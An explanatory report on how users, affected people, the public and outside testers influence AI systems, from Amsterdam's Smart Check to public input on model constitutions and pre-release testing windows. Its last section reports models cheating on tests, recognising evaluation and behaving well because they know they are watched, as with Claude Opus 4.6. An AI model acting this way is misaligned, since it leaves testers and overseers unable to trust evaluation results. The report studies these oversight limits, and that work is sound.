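The effect of a review also depends on the kind of concern. Eighteen of the 35 seed-grant statements at Stanford included the question of who was missing from the data or the intended users, which a team can answer before it builds anything. Misuse by strangers is harder to assess. When one team admitted that authoritarian governments might adapt its satellite-image models for surveillance, the panel remarked that naming the danger did nothing to prevent it, but cleared the project without requiring a reply. Another team was developing a way to sense stress at work, which an oppressive employer could abuse. After two rounds of discussion, the team's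 main new commitment was to explain the privacy features in every paper.

The concerns about SPICE were at least as speculative, since they were about a technology that might never exist. They had far more effect because the council would not let the trial go ahead until the team had dealt with them. In the STIR laboratories, the concerns were about specific objects, such as a bin or a bottle of catalyst, and the changes were correspondingly modest.

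The Dutch pilots come closest to confirming the objection. One external developer warned of a "catch-22", because many of the questions can't be properly answered early in a project. That is a good reason to leave some answers blank at first, but not to wait until the algorithm is finished. Straatman and colleagues recommend revising the document as the project proceeds. Their standard format takes about five hours, so a team could go through it twice, once while choosing the target and the data and again before launch.

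## When users and affected people are asked, and what they can change

The reviewers of AI projects at Stanford and in the Dutch pilots were mostly professors and officials. Users and affected people more often give input through participatory design, in which a development team invites them to interviews, workshops or trials. Several researchers have counted how often these invitations extend to the important decisions and found that they seldom do.

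### What participants may decide

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 research papers about AI systems built with participatory methods and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. They sorted the projects by how much say participants had. At the lowest level, a team consults people, for example by asking them to rank options. A team can go further by including them in a debate about those options, or by collaborating with them to design new ones. At the highest level, participants own the process and decide how it runs and what it produces.

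Most projects only consulted people, usually about the interface:

| What the papers reported | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants helped shape the user interface | 80 |
| Project leaders chose who took part | 74 |
| The team went back to the same participants | 18 |
| Participants had input on the model, its features, its objective or its thresholds | 8 |
| The team involved participants in order to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
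| Community members took part from beginning to end | 3 |
| Participants could rule out using AI | 0 |

The zero is partly a result of the method, because if participants had talked a team out of using AI, the project would not have led to a paper about an AI system. The other figures count what teams opened to discussion, so the model may not have changed in all eight projects where participants could comment on it. All these teams described their work as participatory, so ordinary AI projects probably give outsiders less say.

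The interviewees blamed deadlines, budgets and targets set by senior management. They could often discuss with participants how to use AI, but not whether to use it. One admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but argued that this was still better than nothing. Another had come to doubt that companies would change course because of what participants wanted.

### Involvement in commercial teams

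Most of that evidence comes from published research. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) studied commercial practice by surveying 130 people who work on AI and interviewing ten of them. Most of the questions were about one system, so that respondents would report what they had done rather than what they approved of.

Outsiders mostly tested prototypes (42%) or usability (41%). By then a team has normally settled the system's purpose and main features. Eight of the ten interviewees said most outside involvement came late, and one said it started once there was something to show. None of the ten had worked out a system's objective with its users or other affected people. Managers or clients usually set the objective, and only three interviewees mentioned asking outsiders afterwards whether it was worth pursuing.

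Teams also tended to ask people who might pay for the system or use it. Of the respondents, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public. For affected people who were not users, the figures were 32% and 11%. Kallina and colleagues tested whether teams were more likely to involve a group when they expected to affect it, and found no significant difference. However, only about five of the 130 respondents had involved the public, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

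The sample was mainly male and British, and 99 of the 130 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who already cared about it. Stakeholder involvement may therefore be rarer in the industry as a whole than these figures suggest.

Interviewees described obstacles besides lateness. Seven said that what outsiders wanted could clash with their managers' or colleagues' own beliefs about the system, and nearly half said the main difficulty was getting others to act on the findings. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but managers were interested only in the possible bad press. That interviewee also felt pressure to "get the answers that we want". Consulting people a year earlier might not have helped, because the findings would have gone to the same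 managers.

### Why studies disagree about when people take part

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a newer collection of cases, seems to show participation happening early. It maps 131 participatory AI projects, mostly in public, civic and humanitarian settings, and records the stages at which people took part. Many projects count toward more than one stage.

| Stage | Projects with participation |
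|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 85 |
| Data collection | 37 |
| Design | 24 |
| Model development | 9 |
| Training | 16 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Governance | 72 |

The rule for entering the collection explains much of this pattern. A project qualifies only if public documents describe a way for affected people, their representatives or frontline workers to influence decisions. User testing without such influence does not count, which would exclude much of the commercial work in Kallina and colleagues' survey. Communities also led 39 of the projects, so they were present when the problem was chosen. Mushkani warns that the counts describe the collection and can't be used to estimate how common participation is.

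The collection also has a category for influence on decisions, which requires some indication that people's input changed a decision, not just that they were consulted. This is the right distinction, but Mushkani notes that such influence is usually reported in narrative descriptions, which are hard to check. The published results don't include the number of projects in which input changed a decision, so they show where people had a chance to influence a system but not how often they succeeded.

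Another view is that communities have the least influence after a system's release. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, a commentary on the website of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, draws on its author's fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines and does not represent the OECD's official position. The author argues that communities often help with design, data and model development, but that control then returns to whoever built or commissioned the system. Later updates and new uses may require just as many decisions, and the community has no say in them.

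Kallina and colleagues found that involvement comes late, but by "late" they mostly mean testing a prototype before release, which would fall under design in the commentary. The two accounts are consistent if outsiders have little say over a system's purpose, some opportunity to comment while the team is building it, and little authority once it is running.

Kallina and colleagues asked commercial teams whom they had involved and how, while the commentary is about who can make binding decisions in humanitarian projects. A company could collect comments from its users every day after release without letting them decide anything.

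The commentary has less evidence for its claim about the period after release. It relies on a review of 80 projects, apparently the one by Delgado and colleagues. That review found that participants rarely had much authority, but it did not compare their authority before and after deployment. Mushkani's figures only partly support the claim, since participation was fairly uncommon at deployment but common in governance.

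The author is also working on a possible remedy in Malawi, where researchers from New York University and local partners are building a voice-based system for reporting crises. They intend community councils to oversee its data, updates and deployment. Travel, translation and payments to members cost more than a typical AI development budget. The author calls this work an early experiment, so it can't yet show whether such councils change decisions.

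### How participants wrote a rule for sharing food

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) developed a way for the people affected by an algorithm to set its policy, which gave them direct influence on what it tried to achieve. They tried it on a service that delivers donated food, where the algorithm chooses who receives each donation. Sending food to the nearest organisation is efficient, but one further away may need it more.

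In *WeBuildAI*, the participants could hardly meet to discuss every delivery, so each built a computational model of their own views, and the models voted on their behalf. One researcher who had used this kind of method told Delgado and colleagues that people can't vote a hundred times a day, and that there may be only a minute or so to make each allocation.

As an invented example, suppose a driver, a donor and a charity worker each have a model that scores possible recipients. Each model starts with a number for how much the recipient needs food and subtracts a penalty for every minute of travel. The penalty is 0.5 a minute for the driver, 0.25 for the donor and 0.1 for the charity worker. Each model then gives two points to its highest-scoring recipient and one to the second-highest.

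| Recipient | Minutes away | Need | Driver's score | Donor's score | Charity worker's score | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 5 | 2 | −0.5 (first) | 0.75 (third) | 1.5 (third) | 2 |
| Centre | 15 | 6 | −1.5 (second) | 2.25 (first) | 4.5 (second) | 4 |
| South | 30 | 9 | −6 (third) | 1.5 (second) | 6 (first) | 3 |

Centre gets the food, though only one model ranks it first. A rule based only on distance would have sent the food to North. The penalties build the participants' opinions into the algorithm, so those opinions affect every later donation without another meeting.

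But the vote's organisers still have a good deal of power. If they gave the driver's model four votes, North would win eight points to seven. They may also have decided that need and distance were the only things to consider. Delgado and colleagues raise a similar concern about voting methods in general, in which people often rank options that experts have already chosen.

*WeBuildAI* (2019) reports that participants in the food project felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. It also reports that the project made the process fairer and improved how the algorithm distributed the food. Building the models exposed inconsistencies in the decisions people at the organisation had been making.

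These changes affected the algorithm's objective, which participants could influence in very few of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed. The team that invented the method also evaluated it, so an independent trial would be stronger evidence. Participants decided how an algorithm should distribute food, which is easier to settle by voting than whether to use an algorithm at all.

### The order of events in Amsterdam

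The Participation Council in Amsterdam wanted to decide whether there should be an algorithm. The dates below come mainly from an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw, which the Pulitzer Center republished, and from the city's account on Openresearch.amsterdam.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The city begins designing Smart Check |
| Autumn 2021 | Staff first present the plan to the Participation Council |
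| March 2022 | The Participation Council asks the city to stop |
| May 2022 | The first model proves to be biased against migrants and men |
| March 2023 | The elected city council learns about the coming pilot |
| Spring and summer 2023 | The model screens real applications |
| Early November 2023 | Hans de Zwart advises the city to end the project |
| Late November 2023 | Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible, stops the pilot |
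| April 2024 | The elected city council agrees with his decision |

The sources give different dates for the pilot. The Algorithm Register has April to July, the city's account has April to August, and Lighthouse Reports has June to August. The order of events is the same in all three.

The Participation Council objected before the pilot, but about two years after design work began. By then the city had already chosen the system's purpose. City staff treated the objection as a list of things to fix and removed some variables.

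The city also had to choose a measure of fairness, and decided to compare the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. The first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of Dutch applicants, so by this measure it was harder on those without Dutch nationality. But among the people it flagged, the model was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the others, so by that measure it was harder on the Dutch. Lighthouse Reports explains that the city chose the first measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This was a value judgement, and people who had been through such investigations could have had useful views on it. Neither the reporters nor the city mentions the Participation Council taking part in the decision.

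Elected politicians had little influence either. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, learned of the project in the month the pilot was due to start, after staff had worked on it for years. She felt the city was telling the council about the system rather than asking it to decide.

After the team adjusted the training data to remove the bias against migrants, de Zwart warned that the model could still treat smaller groups unfairly, such as women from migrant families. He was right that removing one bias did not make the system fair, though he did not predict exactly what happened. In the pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports also found that the adjustment had worsened the model's existing bias against full-time parents.

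The city and the journalists still disagree about how well the pilot went. According to the city, the model seemed to work better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people, and the test for bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found neither improvement. Its analysis is better documented, because the city ran the journalists' tests on the data and gave them the totals. But the journalists could not see the individual records and had to trust the city to report the results correctly.

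Both accounts agree that the city could not show that the model was free of discrimination. The city had to show this to go ahead, and the team had known since the May 2022 test that the project would end if it could not correct the bias. This requirement helps explain why results from the last stage had so much effect. Poor accuracy alone might not have ended the project, since the team could have flagged fewer people by raising the score at which the model flagged an application.

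The city calls citizen participation crucial to the system's development, but its account doesn't show that the objection of March 2022 caused the decision of November 2023. Other pressures came at about the time of the decision. De Zwart gave his advice only weeks before Groot Wassink decided, and Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes officials ending the project as political pressure mounted.

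The Participation Council did not last much longer than the pilot. On 12 December 2023, the mayor and aldermen proposed repealing the ordinance that governed it (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The city's published decision does not link the proposed repeal to Smart Check.

### Too late, or too little power?

Kallina and colleagues favour asking people earlier, because outsiders who first see a system as a prototype can usually change only small things. They suggest a compulsory assessment at the start of a project, in which the developer would report how it agreed the system's objective with affected people.

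Other researchers think lack of power is the deeper problem. Delgado and colleagues summarize a distinction by Mona Sloane and colleagues between participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Someone who labels training data, for example, takes part in the work but may have no say over the result. Mushkani cites Sloane and colleagues for the warning that communities can supply data or legitimacy without gaining influence or any benefit. Abeba Birhane and colleagues separate participation meant to improve an algorithm's performance from participation meant to improve the process or to explore a question together. They also point out that there is no agreed minimum standard for judging participation. If lack of power is the deeper problem, an early workshop may achieve no more than a late one.

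These explanations lead to different predictions. If timing is the main problem, holding the same consultation earlier should produce more changes. If power is the main problem, holding it earlier should make little difference, but a binding vote should help at any stage when the choice is still open. None of these studies made that comparison.

The two cases give some support to the argument about power. Both groups joined after somebody had chosen the algorithm's task. The food-service participants built models that determined the rule, whereas the Participation Council could only advise, and it obtained much less. But the groups also had different aims. The food-service participants were helping to improve an algorithm, while the Participation Council thought the city should not use one, so a vote on how much weight to give an applicant's assets would not have satisfied it.

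Lateness can't fully explain why the city rejected the objection in March 2022, because stopping the project would have been easy. An objection in 2019, before staff had spent years on the project, might have been more persuasive, but the managers would still have been free to ignore it.

The formula for the chance of a change shows how the two explanations combine. Suppose there is a 50% chance that outsiders know something specific, a 60% chance that the choice is still open, and only a 10% chance that the decision-maker will act. The chance of a change is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 3%. Asking earlier might raise the chance of an open choice to 90%, but the result would be only 4.5%. If a binding vote instead raised the chance of action to 90%, the result would be 27%. These numbers are invented. Timing would matter more with a more receptive decision-maker, but asking earlier could also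 lower the chance that outsiders know something specific, because they would know less about the system.

*Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) proposes both remedies. Communities would help define the problem at the start, and would have veto rights and shared checkpoints throughout a system's life. The proposal came out of four workshops in Montréal with 20 researchers, industry practitioners and advocates. It is not evidence that vetoes work. One participant said that monthly meetings would be possible only if the budget covered childcare and travel.

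A veto also raises the question of who should hold it. The Participation Council had 15 members, while about 35,000 people in Amsterdam were receiving welfare at the end of 2024, and they may not all have agreed. Blocking Smart Check in 2022 would also have left applicants with the existing caseworker process, which had its own biases and which a veto over new systems would not have let the council fix. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, said the group had always considered that process discriminatory too.

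A right to appeal individual decisions may not be an adequate substitute for earlier input. Max Planck Society researchers asked benefit recipients about the use of AI in welfare decisions. A hypothetical right of appeal increased their trust only slightly and did not change their basic opposition, according to the society's *Automatically disadvantaged*. The study measured attitudes, so it doesn't show how often appeals would correct mistakes. But these respondents objected to using the system at all, and an appeal challenges a single decision after the system is in use.

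## Public input into the written rules of language models

Participants in *WeBuildAI* could influence an algorithm's objective because researchers turned the participants' views into a rule. The public could influence language models in a similar way, since some developers write down how a model should behave and train it on that text. Much of this training happens in post-training, so public comments can still affect a model after the developer has paid for pretraining.

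### From an opinion to a trained model

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, calls its written rules a constitution. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to find out whether the public could write one. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how an opinion reached the model:

1. People propose rules and vote on each other's proposals. One proposal was "AI should be respectful".
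2. Researchers select the proposals with enough support and merge those that say the same thing.
3. They reword each one as an instruction for comparing answers, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful".
4. In post-training, the model writes pairs of answers to the same request. An AI model picks the answer that better fits an instruction, and training makes answers of that kind more likely.
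5. Researchers test the finished model to see how its behaviour has changed.

The participants controlled only part of the first step, because Anthropic and its partner decided whom to ask, what counted as a suitable rule and how much support a rule needed.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

The 1,002 participants matched the US adult population in age, gender, income and region, but the survey company could not balance the sample by race. The researchers also excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because such people had given poor data in a pilot. This exclusion is understandable, but it left out some people who are affected by these systems but don't use them.

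Participants voted on Polis, an online platform where people can agree with a statement, disagree or pass. They had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. Huang and colleagues supplied 21 statements to show what a proposal might look like, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. They doubt that these examples made much difference, since mainly the first voters would have seen them, but they did not check this by running the full process without the examples.

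Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 per participant. Moderators then cut the list to 275 statements. They removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive statements, but also some serious requests. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a new constitution would not give the model a way to report crimes. Participants could therefore influence how the model answered, but they could not ask for a different kind of system.

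The researchers sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions and gave each statement a score for "group-aware consensus":

score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

For example, suppose group A is twice as large as group B. A statement supported by 98% of A and 55% of B has about 84% support overall, but scores only 0.98 × 0.55 = 0.54. One supported by 86% of each group scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would have entered the constitution.

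Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the best-supported public statements until they also had 95, to make the two comparable. That cut-off was not based on how much agreement a rule should have. If Anthropic's constitution had been shorter, statements would have needed more support to be included.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) treats the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI but warns that it involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring reduces this problem when a minority votes as a distinct group, but does much less for a minority spread across both groups. If one person in ten in each group objected to a rule and everyone else agreed, the rule would score 0.81 and pass easily. Disabled people, for instance, could lose a vote this way on a rule that matters mostly to them.

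### How the public's model differed

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution were already in Anthropic's. The rest focused more on objectivity and on being easy to understand, and included a principle about adapting to people with disabilities. The public's version tended to promote good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's mostly prohibited bad behaviour.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the pretraining data and number of training steps. This is unusually good evidence for research on participation, because the second model shows what would have happened without the public's text.

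| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on many academic subjects | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Social bias, nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |

Elo scores convert wins in head-to-head comparisons into a rating. The two-point gap in helpfulness is well within the margin of error. The gap on a second rating was larger, 0 against 22, but the paper calls it "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in the table, so it is unclear which model did better. Either way, a 22-point gap means that raters would choose one model over the other only about 53% of the time.

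Some answers differed more noticeably. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's constitution explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. On political opinion questions, though, the public's model seems to have declined more often. Its answers also resembled those of every American political group slightly less, probably because the sample of Americans whose input shaped its constitution had asked it to be impartial.

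Both models were experimental, but at least one of the public's ideas reached a product. According to the model card for Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024, the company had added a principle from this research to its own constitution to encourage respect for disability rights. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), an Anthropic policy brief, had argued that public input can expose blind spots in a model's design, and this seems to be an example.

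Anthropic's adoption of a principle suggested by the public is a small change, but it is documented and has a stated source, which most consultations can't show. If half of the 95 ideas were new to Anthropic, the company reported adopting one out of nearly 50. The effect on Claude 3 is unknown. In the experiment, bias fell comparatively sharply for disability, but the two constitutions differed in dozens of ways, so the result can't be attributed to any single principle.

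### OpenAI's survey and its Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), published in February, attributes some of the document's changes to early results from pilot studies with about 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, gives a fuller account.

OpenAI recruited roughly 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their own language. Each saw five to 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each request, and gave reasons. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec.

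OpenAI then had an AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement between the ranking model and participants is less reassuring than it sounds, because two random rankings would agree half the time if OpenAI was counting pairs of answers. The company also acknowledges that the model had already learned from human preference data, so it may have agreed with participants partly because it had learned what people like, even where the Model Spec was vague.

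OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, an AI model looked for patterns, drafted new wording, and kept the drafts that brought the rankings closer to participants' rankings. In the second, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and an AI model checked whether participants' reasons supported them. The researcher was better at subtle cases, and inferred from one conversation that participants would want the model to take account of indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher cannot read every response if the survey grows to a million people.

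Staff then reviewed the proposals. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected others. A summary of the decisions, LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), gives an example of each:

| What participants wanted | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer permission for political content aimed at a broad audience | Adopted | The old wording was ambiguous |
| More political content tailored to particular people | Rejected | Someone could use it to target individuals on a large scale |
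| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It needed more research and product development |

Three examples don't establish an adoption rate, but they fit how OpenAI handles proposals. It separates clarifications, which agree with its existing principles, from changes to the principles themselves. It also says that changes to rules with more authority in the Model Spec are less likely to succeed. OpenAI was therefore most likely to adopt participants' proposals that agreed with its existing principles.

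OpenAI may have been right to reject the change. It has reason to consider what happens when a campaign sends a million such requests, which someone ranking four answers to one request does not. But the company could have put this argument to the participants and asked again. It also did not show them the final proposals, so it can't be sure that even the changes it adopted were what they meant.

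OpenAI promised to include the adopted changes in the next version of the Model Spec. It alone decided which suggestions to accept, as the builder did with the Participation Council in Amsterdam.

### When a new rule doesn't change the model

A developer can quickly rewrite a sentence in a model's written rules, but the model may go on behaving as before. Anthropic warns in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

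Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely a model follows its rules, so their experiment with the two constitutions can't settle that question. They found that the public's model tended to endorse principles quoted from its own constitution, while the other model tended not to endorse them. But agreeing with a principle is easier than acting on it, and two of the researchers had written prompts specifically to bring out differences. The public also didn't say what the model should do when two rules conflict, so that was left to the model.

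*C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet investigated how well such models follow individual principles. In its own tests, models trained this way did well on principles about what to avoid but struggled with principles about what to do. If that holds more widely, models may struggle to follow much of this kind of public input, because more than half of the public's principles were about what to do.

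Scores for rule-following can also mislead, because a model whose behavior has not changed will score higher if the developer rewrites the rules to match it. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its models followed the Model Spec much better than its best system from the previous May. It attributed most of the gain to better training but acknowledged that some might come from policy changes. Finding out whether public input has changed a model therefore requires comparing its answers before and after that input, not only its scores against the current rules.

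### Comments on Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a heavily revised constitution in January 2026. Experts in law, psychology and philosophy helped with it, according to IT Pro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. In its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the company says it uses the text at several stages of training and published it partly to get useful feedback from readers.

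Readers of Claude's constitution have made different requests. Yuval Shany, a law professor quoted in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, thinks Anthropic should have produced a version that the general public could follow. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks for more detail about the training and for evidence that the new text changes behaviour. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to promise to consult both Amanda Askell, who works on the document there, and the latest Claude Opus model before any change, and to say publicly if it overrules either. That would make revisions more transparent but give people outside the company no new role.

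Anthropic also asked 15 Christian leaders for advice on Claude's ethics at one meeting, according to the National Catholic Reporter's *Why AI company Anthropic helping launch Pope Leo XIV's encyclical*. By May 2026 it had spoken with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, the company says it hopes these talks "might inform" Claude's constitution, but it reports no change to the text.

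A conversation with outside scholars of neuroscience and character led to an experiment at Anthropic. The scholars had talked about how a mentor can act as an outside conscience, and Anthropic's researchers then gave Claude a tool it could use mid-task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests. Anthropic gives no figures and has not yet worked out how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing. Still, the conversation produced a specific idea, and engineers could add such a tool without waiting for a new version of the constitution.

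Véliz, a critic of these talks, told Scientific American that religious language around AI can make honest conversation harder and encourage obedience to company leaders. The choice of guests also matters because, although clergy and philosophers know a lot about moral character, a benefit claimant or a call-centre worker may know more about how a model's mistakes affect people.

### Microsoft's draft

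Microsoft has asked for comments at an earlier point. On 14 September 2026 it opened a consultation on a code of conduct for its models, which Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) announced. The draft code is 37 pages long, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). It forbids models from helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out offensive cyber operations or trying to evade human oversight.

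Microsoft was not yet training models on the draft when it asked for comments. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the company planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year and use it to guide development in 2027 and beyond. Commenters therefore had a specific text to criticise before any model, customer or product depended on it. But Microsoft had already chosen the code's overriding objective, that people must keep meaningful control over AI, and it will decide which comments to accept. An open consultation also attracts people who already care about the subject, whereas the sample that voted on Polis was balanced.

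No revised code or summary of the comments seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so there is no evidence yet that any comment changed the text. When the revision comes out, readers will be able to compare it with the draft. They will still need Microsoft's reasons for the changes, because the company might have made some of them anyway. To learn whether the new wording affects behaviour, Microsoft would have to train otherwise identical models on the two versions, as Huang and colleagues did with their constitutions.

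## When outside testers get access to frontier models

People can comment on a model's written rules before the model exists, but outside testers need a trained model. They usually get access to a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, after pretraining and only days or weeks before release. The developer can still change post-training and filters at that point. Whether testers can give the developer a reason to change them depends on how much time they have and how closely their version resembles the one the public will use.

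### Dates and durations

Developers often name their outside testers without disclosing how long the tests lasted. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the durations that are public, mostly from system cards and testers' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, with spot checks and corrections, and miclchen refers readers who need verified information to the original documents. At least one attribution looks doubtful, since a sentence credited to "Stein et al." appears in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). The dates are reliable enough to distinguish weeks from days, but not to establish a difference of a single day.

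Four organisations ran most of the tests below. METR, a research group, measures how much AI systems can do on their own. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body. Apollo Research looks for models that deceive their developers, and SecureBio is a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic biological risks. The rows up to GPT-5.5 are based mainly on miclchen's list, and dashes mark missing figures.

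| Model and release | Tester | First access | Time spent testing | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Recruited experts | Recruitment began August 2022 | — | — |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 September | 6 days | — |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | — | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | — | 15 days, or three weeks | — |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 10 July | 3 weeks | Pre-release checkpoint |
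| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | AISI | 22 September | Under a week | Early snapshot |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | AISI | 13 November | 8 days | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | AISI | — | 3 working days | Early snapshot |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | 24 January | — | Two checkpoints |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 April | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |
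| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June 2026 (limited preview) | METR | — | — | Final checkpoint |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | AISI | None before release | None before release | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | AISI and Apollo Research | — | — | — |

OpenAI started recruiting experts seven months before GPT-4's release, so any one expert had the model for less time than that. The two figures for o3, from OpenAI's system card and METR's report, may describe the same period, because three working weeks contain 15 working days.

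Among the recent models, GPT-5 has the longest documented period of pre-release access for outside testers. METR received a checkpoint four weeks before release, worked for three weeks and shared preliminary results on 1 August, which left OpenAI six days to act on them.

Access dates can overstate how long outside testers have to work, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of the model on a Saturday, 12 days before release, and a second on the Monday. That left eight working days, and Apollo has indicated that it tested for less time than the dates suggest. The model's outputs often mentioned that it was being tested, so its good behaviour proved little. Apollo expected that better experiments would take significant time to design, and it decided not to give a formal assessment.

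A missing assessment is easy to notice, but a reader of the system card could easily be reassured by a short test that finds little. AISI had three working days with an early snapshot of the same model.

Publication dates are easier to find than access dates for the models of autumn 2026. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes tests of that model by AISI and Apollo Research. AISI posted an evaluation of the model on 28 September, 25 days after release, but the posting date doesn't show when the testing happened. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 dated 22 September and done in partnership with Anthropic.

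### Are the windows getting shorter?

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was allowing testers less time than it had for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes one tester from that report as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

In July 2026, testers made a similar complaint about the industry in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Some said they were getting days instead of weeks to test a model. Several testers often have to share one connection to the model, with a cap on its use, so they can't run large tests in the time they have. The article includes no reply from the AI companies about how long testers get.

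The table shows the drop since GPT-4 that the testers describe, but it doesn't show a steady decline after that. METR's time rose from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. AISI's fell from eight days to three working days between two versions of Claude Opus. The table covers only a few tests and omits any whose length nobody disclosed, which could include the shortest ones.

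Testers may also learn less from a test of the same length than they used to. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when someone is evaluating them. Testers then have to spend part of their time working out whether they can trust a result.

### The 20-day standard

Two documents from 2025 suggest how long a test should take. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, says more cautiously that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for substantially novel systems, which leaves room for a shorter test of a minor update.

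Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have given outside testers more than 20 business days. METR first got access to GPT-5 20 weekdays before its release, but used only about three-quarters of them. AISI had three days with Claude Opus 4.6, which is 15% of the 20-business-day standard. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, six of them weekdays.

In one to three weeks, testers can run existing tests, try standard ways of getting round safeguards, and find obvious weaknesses. They usually need longer to design new tests, build the software that lets a model attempt long tasks, or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. The failure with Claude Opus 4.6 came from this lack of time, since Apollo needed experiments that didn't exist yet.

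This reasoning draws on published evaluations, earlier research and conversations with experts, so it doesn't measure how many more faults testers find in the fourth week than in the first. Twenty days may still be too few, since testers reportedly took about twice as long to find some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities.

Longer tests also have costs. The developer has to assign staff to support them and may have to delay the launch.

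### How access affects the time needed

What testers can achieve in a week depends partly on what the developer lets them see. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access:

| Level | What testers can do with the model | Information about it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send requests and read the answers, including the model's written reasoning | Minimal | At least 20 business days |
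| 2 | Also see some internal values and train the model further on their own data | Substantial | At least 20 business days |
| 3 | Examine and alter all its internal workings | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days |

By these definitions, a one-week test is too short for even the lowest level. The paper isn't entirely consistent about level 1. It describes that level as leaving too little time to repeat or design tests, but assigns it 20 days, which it elsewhere describes as enough for both.

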